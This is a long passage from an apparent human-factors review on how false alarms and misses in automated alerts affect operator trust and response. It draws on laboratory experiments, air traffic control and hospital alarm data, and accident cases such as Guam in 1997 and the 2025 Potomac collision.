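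An average compliance rate of 50% can also hide large differences between operators. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant. When they had no way to check an alert, most adopted a nearly all-or-nothing policy and either answered or ignored at least 90% of alerts. Participants ignored that many only when half or fewer of the alerts were true. An average of 50% could therefore mean that half of the operators answer nearly every alert and the other half answer almost none, in which case only the second half would need training.

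Manzey and colleagues then let participants check whether an alert was true. The share of alerts they ignored fell sharply, and it stayed lower even when checking took more work. Participants began to ignore alerts again when their other task became more demanding. The cry-wolf effect therefore depends on more than the system's record of false alarms. Operators who can easily check an alert have much less reason to ignore it, and many laboratory tasks don't let participants check.

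### Why obvious errors may cost more trust

In 2006 Madhavan and colleagues compared aids that made mistakes on easy cases with aids that made them only on difficult ones. Participants searched for targets with help from an aid that sometimes missed them and, in a second study, also gave false alarms. According to Müller's summary of the result in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images that look easy to them. Misses and false alarms on easy cases had similar effects on trust.

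This reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a good aid misses 1% of easy targets and 20% of hard ones, while a poor aid misses 20% of easy targets and 40% of hard ones. An operator who has no idea which aid they have should think the poor one twice as likely after seeing a hard target missed, and twenty times as likely after seeing an easy target missed. One missed easy target can therefore be much stronger evidence of a poor aid than several missed hard ones.

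The inference works only if the same cases are easy for the person and the machine. Müller notes that people tend to judge what an image-recognition system can recognize by what they can see themselves, but these systems sometimes fail on images that no person would get wrong. An error that looks stupid may therefore come from an unusual weakness in a system that is otherwise better than its user. Users would then trust the system less on all images, when they should trust it less only on the kind that causes the problem.

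Müller tested how people judge such errors in three experiments, each with 33 members of the public. Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed them by hand and no real AI was involved. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI found everyone, 66 when it missed somebody who was relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed somebody in plain view. Even a miss that was easy to excuse therefore lowered the rating by about 29 points, and missing somebody in plain view lowered it by only 12 more.

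Danger affected participants' ratings more than visibility did. Participants gave the AI 36 points on average when it missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when the person was far away and off the tracks. They had been told that the AI could only detect people and could not assess risk, so they were rating it partly on preventing collisions, which was not its task.

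The second experiment added false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest or poster. Participants rated misses at 65 and false alarms at 79, the opposite of what the cry-wolf literature would suggest. Most of this gap came from where the errors occurred, because the AI missed many people on the tracks but almost never highlighted an object there. Off the tracks, misses scored lower than false alarms close to the train (69 against 78), but nearly the same at medium and long distances. In the third experiment, a false alarm in a sequence that already contained a miss lowered the AI's rating by 6 points, compared with about 16 for a false alarm alone in the second experiment.

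These ratings measure performance rather than trust, and participants never had to act on the AI's output and were never interrupted by it. In other experiments, false alarms do much of their harm to the operator's own work. Müller's participants could look at each error and take time to consider its consequences. They were also laypeople, and Müller expects that railway staff or AI specialists might judge quite differently.

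### The dispute over which error is worse

Dixon and colleagues proposed that false alarms do more harm partly because people notice them more. If so, the difference should shrink when both errors are equally noticeable. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 participants in the drone experiment that Yamani had described. An aid warned of collisions between simulated drones, and the experimenters made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one, which is broadly consistent with Meyer's account.

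Yamani reports that the imperfect aids were 70% reliable and that trust grew during the experiment only among people whose aid made no errors. Two different trust questionnaires showed the same pattern. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms are not inherently worse for trust than misses. It is weaker evidence for full independence, because false alarms may have reduced reliance a little even though reliance was higher with false alarms than with misses.

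*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in trust when an aid's false-alarm rate changed, whether or not participants had been told the rates. Seventy people, recruited at Dalhousie University in Canada for psychology course credit, looked for mines in sonar images with an aid that drew a box around anything suspicious. The aid gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one block and 24% in another.

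The design helps explain why trust did not change. The experimenters kept the aid's sensitivity and overall reliability constant, so the six extra false alarms replaced six misses, and the aid made 17 errors in 100 trials either way. If people give the two errors roughly equal weight, their trust should stay the same. The share of alerts that were true also fell only from 87% to 79%, and participants received no feedback during these blocks, so those who hadn't been told the rates had little chance to notice the change. These uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine themselves when the aid gave more false alarms, rather than ignoring it.

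Müller cites a 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes made people perform worse but did not lower their trust in it. Designers who relied on trust ratings to find harmful errors would have missed these mistakes.

Some experiments suggest that misses affect operators more than false alarms do. Schuler describes one by Gérard and Manzey (2010), again with a simulated chemical plant, in which they varied how often real faults occurred. The positive predictive value ranged from 10% to 90% and the negative predictive value from 98% to 41%. Participants changed their behaviour strongly after small differences in negative predictive value, but showed no such shift in their responses to alerts. This may partly reflect the scale. A fall in negative predictive value from 98% to 95% looks small, but it means that the share of silences during which there is a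 fault has risen from 2% to 5%. A participant who checks more often may be reacting to two and a half times as many misses.

An alert with many false alarms can even be better than a balanced one. Schuler reports that the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments did better at both spotting traffic conflicts and a simultaneous tracking task when the alert's threshold was low enough to give about four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each. Most alerts were still true at the lower threshold, and the extra false alarms came with fewer misses. Dixon and colleagues' students nominally faced the same kind of tradeoff, but nearly half of their alerts were false.

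Schuler also pooled the results of many experiments in which people did two tasks at once in a meta-analysis that separated people who followed the system without checking from those who checked first. As positive predictive value rose, people followed more alerts blindly (regression coefficient 0.74), and as negative predictive value rose, they accepted more silences blindly (0.89). They checked less as these values rose, with coefficients of −0.52 for alerts and −0.90 for silences. The difference between the last two coefficients suggests that misses may affect checking more than false alarms do, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

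The meta-analysis measured behaviour, not trust, and the two may change by different amounts. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which higher reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised dependence on the system. Studies that measure trust will therefore tend to find a larger effect of unreliable alerts than studies that measure behaviour.

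The experiments don't show that one type of error is generally worse than the other. False alarms usually reduce compliance more than misses do, and they can disrupt other work, especially when they are frequent and hard to check. Misses reduce reliance more, and people judge them harshly when they could have killed someone. Much of the apparent difference in trust seems to come from how noticeable and how dangerous the errors are.

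### How laboratory conditions affect the comparison

Events were frequent in these experiments, which raised the share of alerts that were true but also made silence much more likely to mean a missed event than it would be in real use. Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone alert missed 80% of failures. If only 1% of trials had contained a failure, fewer than 1% of the silent trials would have contained one, compared with 44% in the experiment. Operators who rarely encounter events would probably have more reason than these students to stop answering alerts, and less reason to keep checking between them.

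The aids in these experiments are also unusually unreliable. Yamani calls error rates of around 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high, and Dixon and colleagues' alerts were wrong 40% of the time. Schuler reports that Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and found that people did worse with an aid that was less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. Experiments with aids that unreliable are useful for comparing the two errors, but they can't establish that operators give up on good alerts too easily.

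The experiments also differ in the feedback they gave. Dixon and colleagues' screen flashed green or red after every trial to show students whether they had answered correctly, which revealed every miss within 30 seconds. Knocton and colleagues' participants received no feedback on their answers. Since operators at work may never learn of a miss, experiments with full feedback are likely to overstate how much misses affect them.

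Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Dixon and colleagues paid students \$9 an hour plus a bonus for good performance. Knocton and colleagues promised 10 Canadian dollars to the best quarter of participants and then paid everyone. People with so little to lose may ignore alerts that a nurse or controller would feel obliged to check, which would exaggerate the cry-wolf effect. But if Chancey and colleagues are right that trust guides behaviour only when there is a risk, losing trust will seem to matter less in a safe laboratory than it does in real work.

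The experiments are also short. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment spent 50 minutes on the task, including practice. In Sanchez and colleagues' experiment, older adults took longer than younger ones to reach the same pattern of behaviour. A shorter session could therefore have made age seem to have a lasting effect on trust, when it affected only how quickly people learned.

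## How controllers and hospital staff respond to real alerts

Controllers and nurses use the same alerts for years, and people can die if they respond badly. Researchers can match the time of each alert with radar tracks, radio recordings or video to find out what the operator did. These records show how operators behave when the consequences are real, which laboratory experiments can't. But nobody asked the operators how much they trusted the system at that moment, and nobody assigned them at random to a system with many or few false alarms. A slow response may therefore have nothing to do with trust.

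### Conflict alerts at American control centres

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among controllers who handle aircraft en route between airports. They analysed 495 conflict alerts, of which 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper with nearly the same number of alerts, they report that the data came from radar tracks at five facilities. They counted a visible change in an aircraft's path as a response.

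Centres with more false alarms also had more alerts without a response. This would happen even if controllers never ignored a true alert, because they don't need to change an aircraft's path for a false alarm. If controllers answered every true alert and no false ones, they would leave 28% of alerts unanswered at a centre where 28% were false, and 58% at a centre where 58% were false. Anyone who compared only the overall response rates could mistake this difference for a cry-wolf effect.

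Wickens and colleagues therefore examined the true alerts separately. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alarms were less likely to respond to true alerts, or slower to do so. They also found no more losses of separation (aircraft coming closer than the rules allow) at those centres.

False alarms did slow the students in Dixon and colleagues' study, although nearly the same share of alerts were true as in the controllers' data. The students had another task and seem to have checked the gauge before answering an alert, whereas watching the aircraft is a controller's main task. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert activated, and a controller who already knows about a conflict doesn't need to check the alert.

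Radar tracks may also be too coarse to reveal the delay found in the laboratory, because the students' delay was about 1.3 seconds and radar updates an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds. Such a short delay would hardly matter when an alert comes a minute or more ahead. The comparison also rests on only five facilities and about 270 true alerts, and no facility had a false-alarm rate below 28%. The result is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect at these centres, but it can't rule out a small one, or a larger one where false alarms are much more common.

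The alerts were least effective for conflicts that were hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths, where controllers could have used them most. In these cases, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. They seem to have left more of the detection to the system and then responded less readily when it alerted them. The airport screeners studied by Hügli and colleagues showed a similar weakness with difficult targets. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the alert's algorithms need no substantial change, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise.

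### Counting nuisance alerts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, reached a less reassuring conclusion from a study it commissioned after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which activate when an aircraft is flying too low or soon will be. The alerts came from 5 en-route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. The researchers used voice recordings as well as automation data, so they could count a spoken warning to a pilot as a response even if neither aircraft changed its path.

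| | Alerts with no response | Estimated nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, en route | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict alerts, terminal | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude warnings, en route | 91% | 97% |
| Altitude warnings, terminal | 61% | 87% |

Allendoerfer and colleagues give the estimates as ranges, 81–87% for conflict alerts and 87–97% for altitude warnings. The ranges match a simple sum. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. If an alert counts as a nuisance whenever the controller did not respond or had already responded, the share for en-route conflict alerts is

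$$62\% + 0.67 \times 38\% \approx 87\%$$

The same sum for terminal facilities gives just over 81%. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) classed only 62% of en-route and 44% of terminal conflict alerts as unnecessary, the percentages in the first column. These lower figures leave out alerts for conflicts the controller was already dealing with.

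Both estimates are based on treating a controller's behaviour as evidence that an alert was useless. This works if the controller judged the situation correctly, but a controller who had stopped paying attention to alerts would leave the same record if the aircraft happened to pass safely. An alert that comes after the controller has instructed the pilot may also be useful if the instruction was not enough or the pilot has not carried it out. The high nuisance rate is therefore consistent with skilled controllers acting before an alert sounds, but also with some controllers no longer paying attention to alerts.

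Allendoerfer and colleagues also found that about a third of the conflict alerts, 31% en route and 36% at terminal facilities, ended so quickly that either the controller had already dealt with the situation or it had resolved itself. None of the alerts without a response ended in an operational error or deviation, a breach of the rules for keeping aircraft apart. That is reassuring about ordinary days, but only between 267 and 376 conflict alerts had no response. With so few, the true rate of errors could still be about 1 in 100, and these alerts exist to prevent events much rarer than that.

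Responses that came after the alert were slow by laboratory standards. IFATCA, which summarises the FAA work, gives a median of about 88 seconds before an instruction to turn, climb or descend and 78 seconds before a spoken warning about other traffic. Controllers took about 38 seconds to give an instruction after an altitude warning. IFATCA suggests that controllers wait to see how a situation develops, and that they regard most altitude warnings as more urgent. An 88-second delay may therefore not be a sign of distrust, as it would seem to be in a laboratory. It can use up most of the one or two minutes' notice that a conflict alert usually gives, so it is only safe if the controller watches both aircraft throughout. The FAA researchers acknowledged that they could not tell what a controller was thinking when an alert came, which would have required stopping a simulation to ask.

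The two groups of researchers drew opposite lessons for the design of alerts, though their data may overlap, since each studied five en-route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA analysis. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because frequent interruptions add to controllers' workload and may desensitise them. Wickens and colleagues tested for desensitisation and found no sign of it. The added workload can be a good reason to reduce nuisance alerts even without a cry-wolf effect, because a needless interruption takes up a controller's attention even if the controller responds perfectly to the next alert.

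### Two true alerts in eleven months

An air traffic system in West Africa had a far higher rate of false alarms. Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), analysed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that the system recorded in the region's upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed each one, checking how many aircraft it involved and how far apart they were. They judged 313 of the alerts false, or 99.4%. (The paper's abstract prints 99.9%.)

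Most of these alerts did not involve two aircraft. The system combines radar with ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. ADS-B positions arrive every second and radar positions every 5 to 12 seconds, and the system often failed to match the two. It then treated one aircraft as two, at the same altitude and no distance apart, and raised an alert. An aircraft and its own duplicate caused 229 alerts, and two false positions with no aircraft caused another 29, together 82% of all alerts.

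The other 55 false alarms concerned two real aircraft that were far enough apart. Diack and colleagues attribute them partly to the system's configuration and partly to controllers' habit of closing a flight record just before the aircraft left their airspace. The system could then raise an alert about that aircraft and an arriving one, even if they were the required 1,000 feet apart. Controllers closed records early even though they knew this could happen. Diack and colleagues think they did so to reduce the number of flights they had to manage.

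The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said that false alerts increased their workload, ten said that they reduced their situation awareness (their grasp of where the aircraft are and what will happen next), and three reported no effect. Nineteen said they usually analysed a false alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they usually inhibited it because there were so many.

These answers are weak evidence about awareness. The controllers answered yes or no from memory, nobody tested what they knew about the traffic during an alert, and people can lose track of a situation without noticing. There was also no comparison group with a better system. The reports from the seven who inhibited alerts are more informative because they describe an action, but they can't show whether those controllers would have missed either of the two true alerts.

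The controllers' complaint about frequency is surprising, since 315 alerts in eleven months is less than one a day for the whole airspace. They may have been tired of alerts that were almost never true, rather than overwhelmed by their number. None of the 315 involved an actual incident. Under the cost-loss rule, even an alert that is true once in 158 times is worth a few seconds' look when a collision could kill hundreds of people. Inhibiting it unread is therefore hard to justify, though it would be easier if the controllers could recognise a duplicate at a glance. Diack and colleagues report that the controllers' other tools worked accurately, including one that compares flight plans to find conflicts earlier.

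### Alarms at the hospital bedside

Hospital monitors produce many more alerts. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital in March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about one every four minutes.

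Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using all the available heart tracings, blood pressure signals and medical records. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Some monitors failed to detect weak heartbeats that were visible in another of the patient's tracings, and some mistook the unusual heartbeat shape that a pacemaker produces for a dangerous rhythm. Patients can also set off a false alarm by brushing their teeth.

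Accurate alarms were often of little use too. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, all but about 12 (93%) were for episodes too short to need treatment. The hospital had also added sound to two alarms that the manufacturer had set to appear as silent messages, one for a pause in the heartbeat and one for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. A patient with persistent atrial fibrillation could set off that alarm repeatedly without any change in condition.

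*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports a more recent count of 565,413 alarms in a newborn unit in Kenya, from devices that measure blood oxygen and pulse. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers infer that many were unwarranted, since a lasting deterioration would have kept the alarm going. Allendoerfer and colleagues reasoned the same way about brief conflict alerts. The inference is plausible for a two-second alarm, but a longer one may have stopped because a nurse beside the baby helped at once.

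These counts measure how many alarms staff hear, not what staff do about them. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours between August 2012 and July 2013. Up to six cameras in each room captured the patient, the monitor, and every door and window through which a nurse could look in. The researchers used the terms "valid" and "actionable" rather than "true" and "false". A valid alarm was right about the patient's condition, and an actionable alarm led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

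| Alarms for clinical conditions | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the patient's condition | 24% | 61% |
| Correct, but no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Action needed | 13% | 1% |

In intensive care, nuisance alerts were the larger problem. For example, 95% of heart-rate alarms there were valid but only 1% were actionable, so a more accurate sensor would have helped very little. On the ward, most alarms were false. A hospital that counted only the total number of unhelpful alarms would not see that the two units needed different remedies.

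Bonafide and colleagues then timed how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. Entering the room or looking in through a door or window counted as a response. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where a quarter of responses took more than 22 minutes. The nurses' phones received a text message for most alarms, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse elsewhere had to go and look to find out whether a heart had stopped or a sensor had come loose.

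Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had had more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Response times were longer after 30 to 79 such alarms than after fewer than 30, and longer still after 80 or more, both in intensive care and on the ward. The test compared each nurse's responses with that same nurse's other responses, so the result can't simply be due to slow nurses happening to have patients with many alarms. Bonafide and colleagues also cite a study of adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery, in which nurses responded more slowly to the quarter of patients with the most alarms.

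This fits a cry-wolf effect, but there are other possible explanations. A loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until somebody fixes it, so if a nurse is slow to arrive for any reason, more alarms will accumulate before the next one. Patients with many alarms may also create more work of other kinds. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, and they say only that alarm fatigue could explain their findings. The cameras may also have changed the nurses' behaviour, since 4 of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

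Even if false alarms did cause the delays, the nurses' trust may have been well calibrated. The count covered only the patient whose alarm was sounding, so a nurse could have learned that one child's monitor was unreliable while still answering other patients' alarms promptly. Lee and See call this specificity, a feature of good trust. Whether the slower responses were safe depends on how often that child's alarms were actionable, and there were too few actionable alarms to tell. Bonafide and colleagues suspect that nurses respond faster to a patient's alarms if they have just had to rescue that patient, but they had too few such cases to test this.

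In a follow-up study in 2014 and 2015, the same group filmed 551 hours of 38 nurses caring for 100 children and analysed many possible influences on their responses together. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), a trade-press report on the results, lists several factors that affect responses: the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, how long the nurse had been working, and physical and mental fatigue. A tired nurse with four patients may be slow to answer even an alarm that has never been wrong, so more accurate alarms might shorten response times by less than the first study suggests.

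Hospital researchers usually call the problem alarm fatigue and define it as desensitisation, meaning that staff stop noticing the alarms. This differs from distrust, in which staff notice an alarm but decide that it is probably false. Researchers can't tell the two apart from video that only shows nobody coming to the room. Drew and colleagues describe a death that became public in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The staff's lack of memory fits desensitisation better than distrust, though they might also have forgotten alarms that they heard and dismissed.

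*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and that evidence is lacking on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. Most researchers assume, reasonably, that more alarms mean more fatigue. But a hospital that halves its alarms can't use this research to predict how much faster its nurses will respond.

### When organisations switch alerts off

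Organisations, as well as individual operators, react to unwanted alerts. In 2023, IFATCA collected examples from its member associations of alerts that an air traffic organisation had disabled or allowed controllers to suppress. One organisation in South America used the sound of a ringing telephone for every kind of safety alert, including minor ones, and turned it off because it would have rung all day. At some European units, a supervisor can have all alerts disabled for a single aircraft, such as one dropping parachutists, which also removes any useful alerts. IFATCA also reports that during a thunderstorm, when many pilots are deliberately flying around the weather, controllers using one common system may switch off the alert for aircraft leaving their planned route.

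Some of these arrangements limit the risk better than others. At one European unit, controllers slow the flow of traffic whenever engineers turn the conflict alert off. Two countries in the Americas use alerts in two stages. Controllers can suppress an early warning to confirm that they are dealing with a conflict, but a second alert, which they can't suppress, activates if the aircraft are still about to come too close. In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended a similar function, like the snooze button on an alarm clock, that would bring back a suppressed alert if the situation met further criteria.

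On the night of 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam, an American island in the Pacific, flew into high ground about 3 miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The air traffic system had a minimum safe altitude warning, which should have alerted controllers to an aircraft flying too low so that they could warn the crew, but officials had switched it off almost completely.

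Investigators found that somebody had deliberately disabled low-altitude alerts in almost all of Guam's airspace. According to *GUAM ARTS-11A MSAW CHRONOLOGY* (1997), the purpose was to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. Settings prepared in March 1993 restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, and the aircraft crashed much closer in, where the warning was disabled.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) gives the probable cause of the KAL801 accident as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It attributes those failures partly to the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training, and the accident partly to the FAA, which had intentionally inhibited the warning and managed the system poorly. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) adds that quality assurance for the warning system was inadequate.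 Even if the alert had worked, the controller would have had to pass it on and the crew would have had to act on it.

The people who changed the settings at Guam accepted more misses to reduce false alarms, as designers do when they raise a threshold, but they went to an extreme. Inside the ring, the system would have been silent whether an aircraft was safe or about to hit a hill, so its silence carried no information. This kind of failure can happen without any controller losing trust in the system. It also wouldn't appear in a study of how controllers respond to alerts, because there would be no alerts to study.

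IFATCA proposed in 2025 that organisations should not deactivate safety nets except when the system is being changed or is not working properly. Controllers could still silence the sound for a short time, but the visual alert would remain until the danger had passed. IFATCA also proposed requiring organisations to configure alerts to minimise nuisance alerts and to review the settings regularly. Without this requirement, a ban on deactivation would leave controllers with the unwanted alerts that had led organisations to switch safety nets off.

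### The Washington collision

The conflict alert near Reagan National Airport was working when a helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025. Such alerts were routine at that tower, according to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert can be heard behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, though several of these caught the same alert still sounding. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes show five separate activations. Controllers also told investigators that the alert could keep sounding after they had dealt with a conflict.

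The NTSB counted 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025 when aeroplanes and helicopters on two local routes came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 when they came within 500 feet. Controllers usually relied on visual separation, in which a helicopter crew reports seeing the aeroplane and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The rules set no minimum distance for this. A tower that routinely lets aircraft pass this close will probably get many conflict alerts for situations its controllers consider normal.

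The two aircraft were under visual separation when they collided, so the controller had reason to believe that the helicopter's crew could see the airliner and would avoid it. Wilson notes that this procedure had repeatedly worked as the controller expected, which made it harder to notice when something was going wrong, especially under a high workload. If he was slow to recognise the danger, misplaced trust in the procedure could explain it just as well as distrust of the alert could.

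The NTSB says the controller was slightly slow to respond to the alert because he was finishing a radio exchange. Then, 17 seconds before the collision, he told the Army crew to pass behind the airliner. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds during this instruction and blocked part of it, so the crew never heard the words "pass behind". The alert came 26 seconds before the collision, and the FAA's researchers put the time from alert to manoeuvre at 20 seconds or more, so there was almost no time for any delay.

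The report cites the 2007 FAA study to say that high rates of nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers and lead to poor responses to critical ones, but it does not state that earlier false or nuisance alerts had desensitised this controller. The FAA study measured how common nuisance alerts were and how often controllers responded, but it did not show that controllers with more nuisance alerts responded worse. Wickens and colleagues compared centres and found no such pattern, although their controllers handled en-route traffic, not the crowded airspace around a city airport.

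The NTSB's recommendation doesn't depend on the answer to that question. The board wants the FAA to make the conflict alert show how severe the conflict is, and to train controllers to use the new version. An FAA manager testified that available software could use different colours or sounds for the three algorithms that trigger the alert. The NTSB expects this to make alerts easier to interpret and to speed up responses to the most critical ones. In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts with several levels of urgency, but when the two aircraft collided more than 17 years later, the tower's system still presented every conflict the same way.

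## Experiments that tell people why the system errs

An organisation that can't remove false alarms can at least tell its staff why they happen, for example that a conflict alert assumes straight flight paths. Experimenters test whether such explanations help by comparing people who are given a reason for a system's errors with people who aren't.

An explanation could raise people's trust in a system, make that trust better calibrated, or improve their decisions, and it could do any of these without the others. It could raise trust whether or not the system works well. Better calibration may require people to trust a poor system less. Decisions improve if people accept more of the system's correct answers without an equal increase in the wrong answers they accept.

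### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

Much of the later work starts from a finding in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier.

The students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable at first. After they had seen it make errors they distrusted it, even if it was in fact reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, but they did so even when the aid didn't deserve it. (Dzindolet and colleagues use "reliance" in the broad sense, for any dependence on the aid.)

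The explanation raised trust whether or not the aid was reliable. This improved calibration for students who had distrusted a reliable aid, but worsened it for those with an unreliable one. An explanation that raises trust in good and bad aids equally does not help people tell them apart. Greater reliance also improves decisions only if the aid is more often right than the person when the two disagree.

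People can infer little about how often an aid errs from knowing why it errs. An aid that mistakes shadows for soldiers might do so on one slide in a hundred or on one in three. People who trust the aid more just because they were told about the shadows are treating an explanation of its errors as evidence that the errors are rare.

An explanation can raise trust for one good reason. If people learn that the aid uses different features than the human eye does, they should treat an error on an easy-looking slide as weaker evidence that the aid is poor. But they may also excuse errors that do reflect a poor aid.

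In Guo and Yang's counting model, greater forgiveness can first improve calibration and then damage it. The invented operator who gives each failure five times the weight of a success, and whose trust settles at 0.64 for an aid that is right 90% of the time, would settle at 0.23 for one that is right 60% of the time. Both figures are far too low. If an explanation persuades the operator to weigh failures and successes equally, trust settles at 0.90 and 0.60, matching the aids' accuracy. If the operator instead gives a failure half the weight of a success, trust settles at 0.95 and 0.75, which is too high for both aids, especially the less accurate one.

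An explanation can therefore do more good when people judged errors harshly beforehand. If failures weigh only 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes, as Yang and colleagues' ratings suggest, trust in the 90% aid would settle between 0.82 and 0.87, and an explanation would have little undeserved distrust to remove.

### A test that found no effect on trust

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020), in *Some cues are more equal than others*, tried a similar explanation on 120 psychology students at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. The students searched 256 X-ray images of cabin baggage for guns and knives, and half of the images contained one. A support system drew a red frame around anything it classed as a weapon and otherwise displayed "No target". It was right 91% of the time (24 errors) for half of the students and 72% of the time (72 errors) for the other half.

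All the students read that the system might sometimes be wrong. Half of them also read that the algorithm may mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look similar. This explanation had no measurable effect on how well students detected weapons, how much they trusted the system or how often they followed its advice.

The explanation did slow students down. When a bag contained a weapon, students who had read the explanation took 1.59 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.37 seconds for the others. When there was no weapon, the explanation slowed only the students with the less accurate system, who took 4.50 seconds instead of 3.54. Chavaillaz and colleagues think it made students more cautious by reminding them that the system could fail. Well-calibrated trust should lead people to take more care with a poor system than with a good one, so the slowdown on bags without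 weapons may be a small sign of better calibration. But the statistical evidence for that slowdown is weak (p = 0.041), and the extra time didn't help students find more weapons. The only benefit the researchers report is a lower workload under the hardest conditions, when the system was less accurate and its false alarms marked objects that looked nothing like weapons.

The trust result is hard to interpret because the ratings didn't depend on the system's reliability either. Students rated their trust only once, at the end, using the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. The ratings averaged 3.96 on a seven-point scale and didn't differ significantly between students whose system made 24 errors and those whose system made 72. The students had noticed the difference, since their average estimates of the system's reliability were about 71% and 62%. They also acted on it, complying with 82%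 of the better system's alerts and 67% of the other's. Since the questionnaire didn't detect the effect of three times as many errors, it may also have missed the effect of a short explanation.

The behavioural results are better evidence that the explanation did little. Compliance and reliance both differed clearly between the two levels of reliability, so the measures could detect a change of that size, but neither changed noticeably with the explanation. The trust ratings also make a large effect, such as a true rise of half a point on the scale, unlikely, given how much they varied and that each group had 60 students.

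### Why the two experiments may disagree

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference between the two studies. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study received feedback on their performance during training, which may have strengthened the effect of the explanation. The students at Fribourg got feedback only on 32 practice images, and after that they could recognise an error only by examining the bag themselves. If an explanation works by softening people's reaction to errors, it will do less for those who notice fewer errors.

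That can't be the whole answer, because the Fribourg students still trusted the system too little in one sense. They underestimated its reliability by about 20 percentage points when it was right 91% of the time and by 10 points when it was right 72% of the time. The explanation could have corrected these underestimates but didn't.

The explanation also fitted the errors poorly. It gave a reason for false alarms but not for misses. It said that the system confused similar objects, but half of the students then saw false alarms on objects that the experimenters had chosen because they didn't look like weapons, such as a plastic box. However, reading the explanation did not increase trust among students who saw false alarms on more weapon-like objects either.

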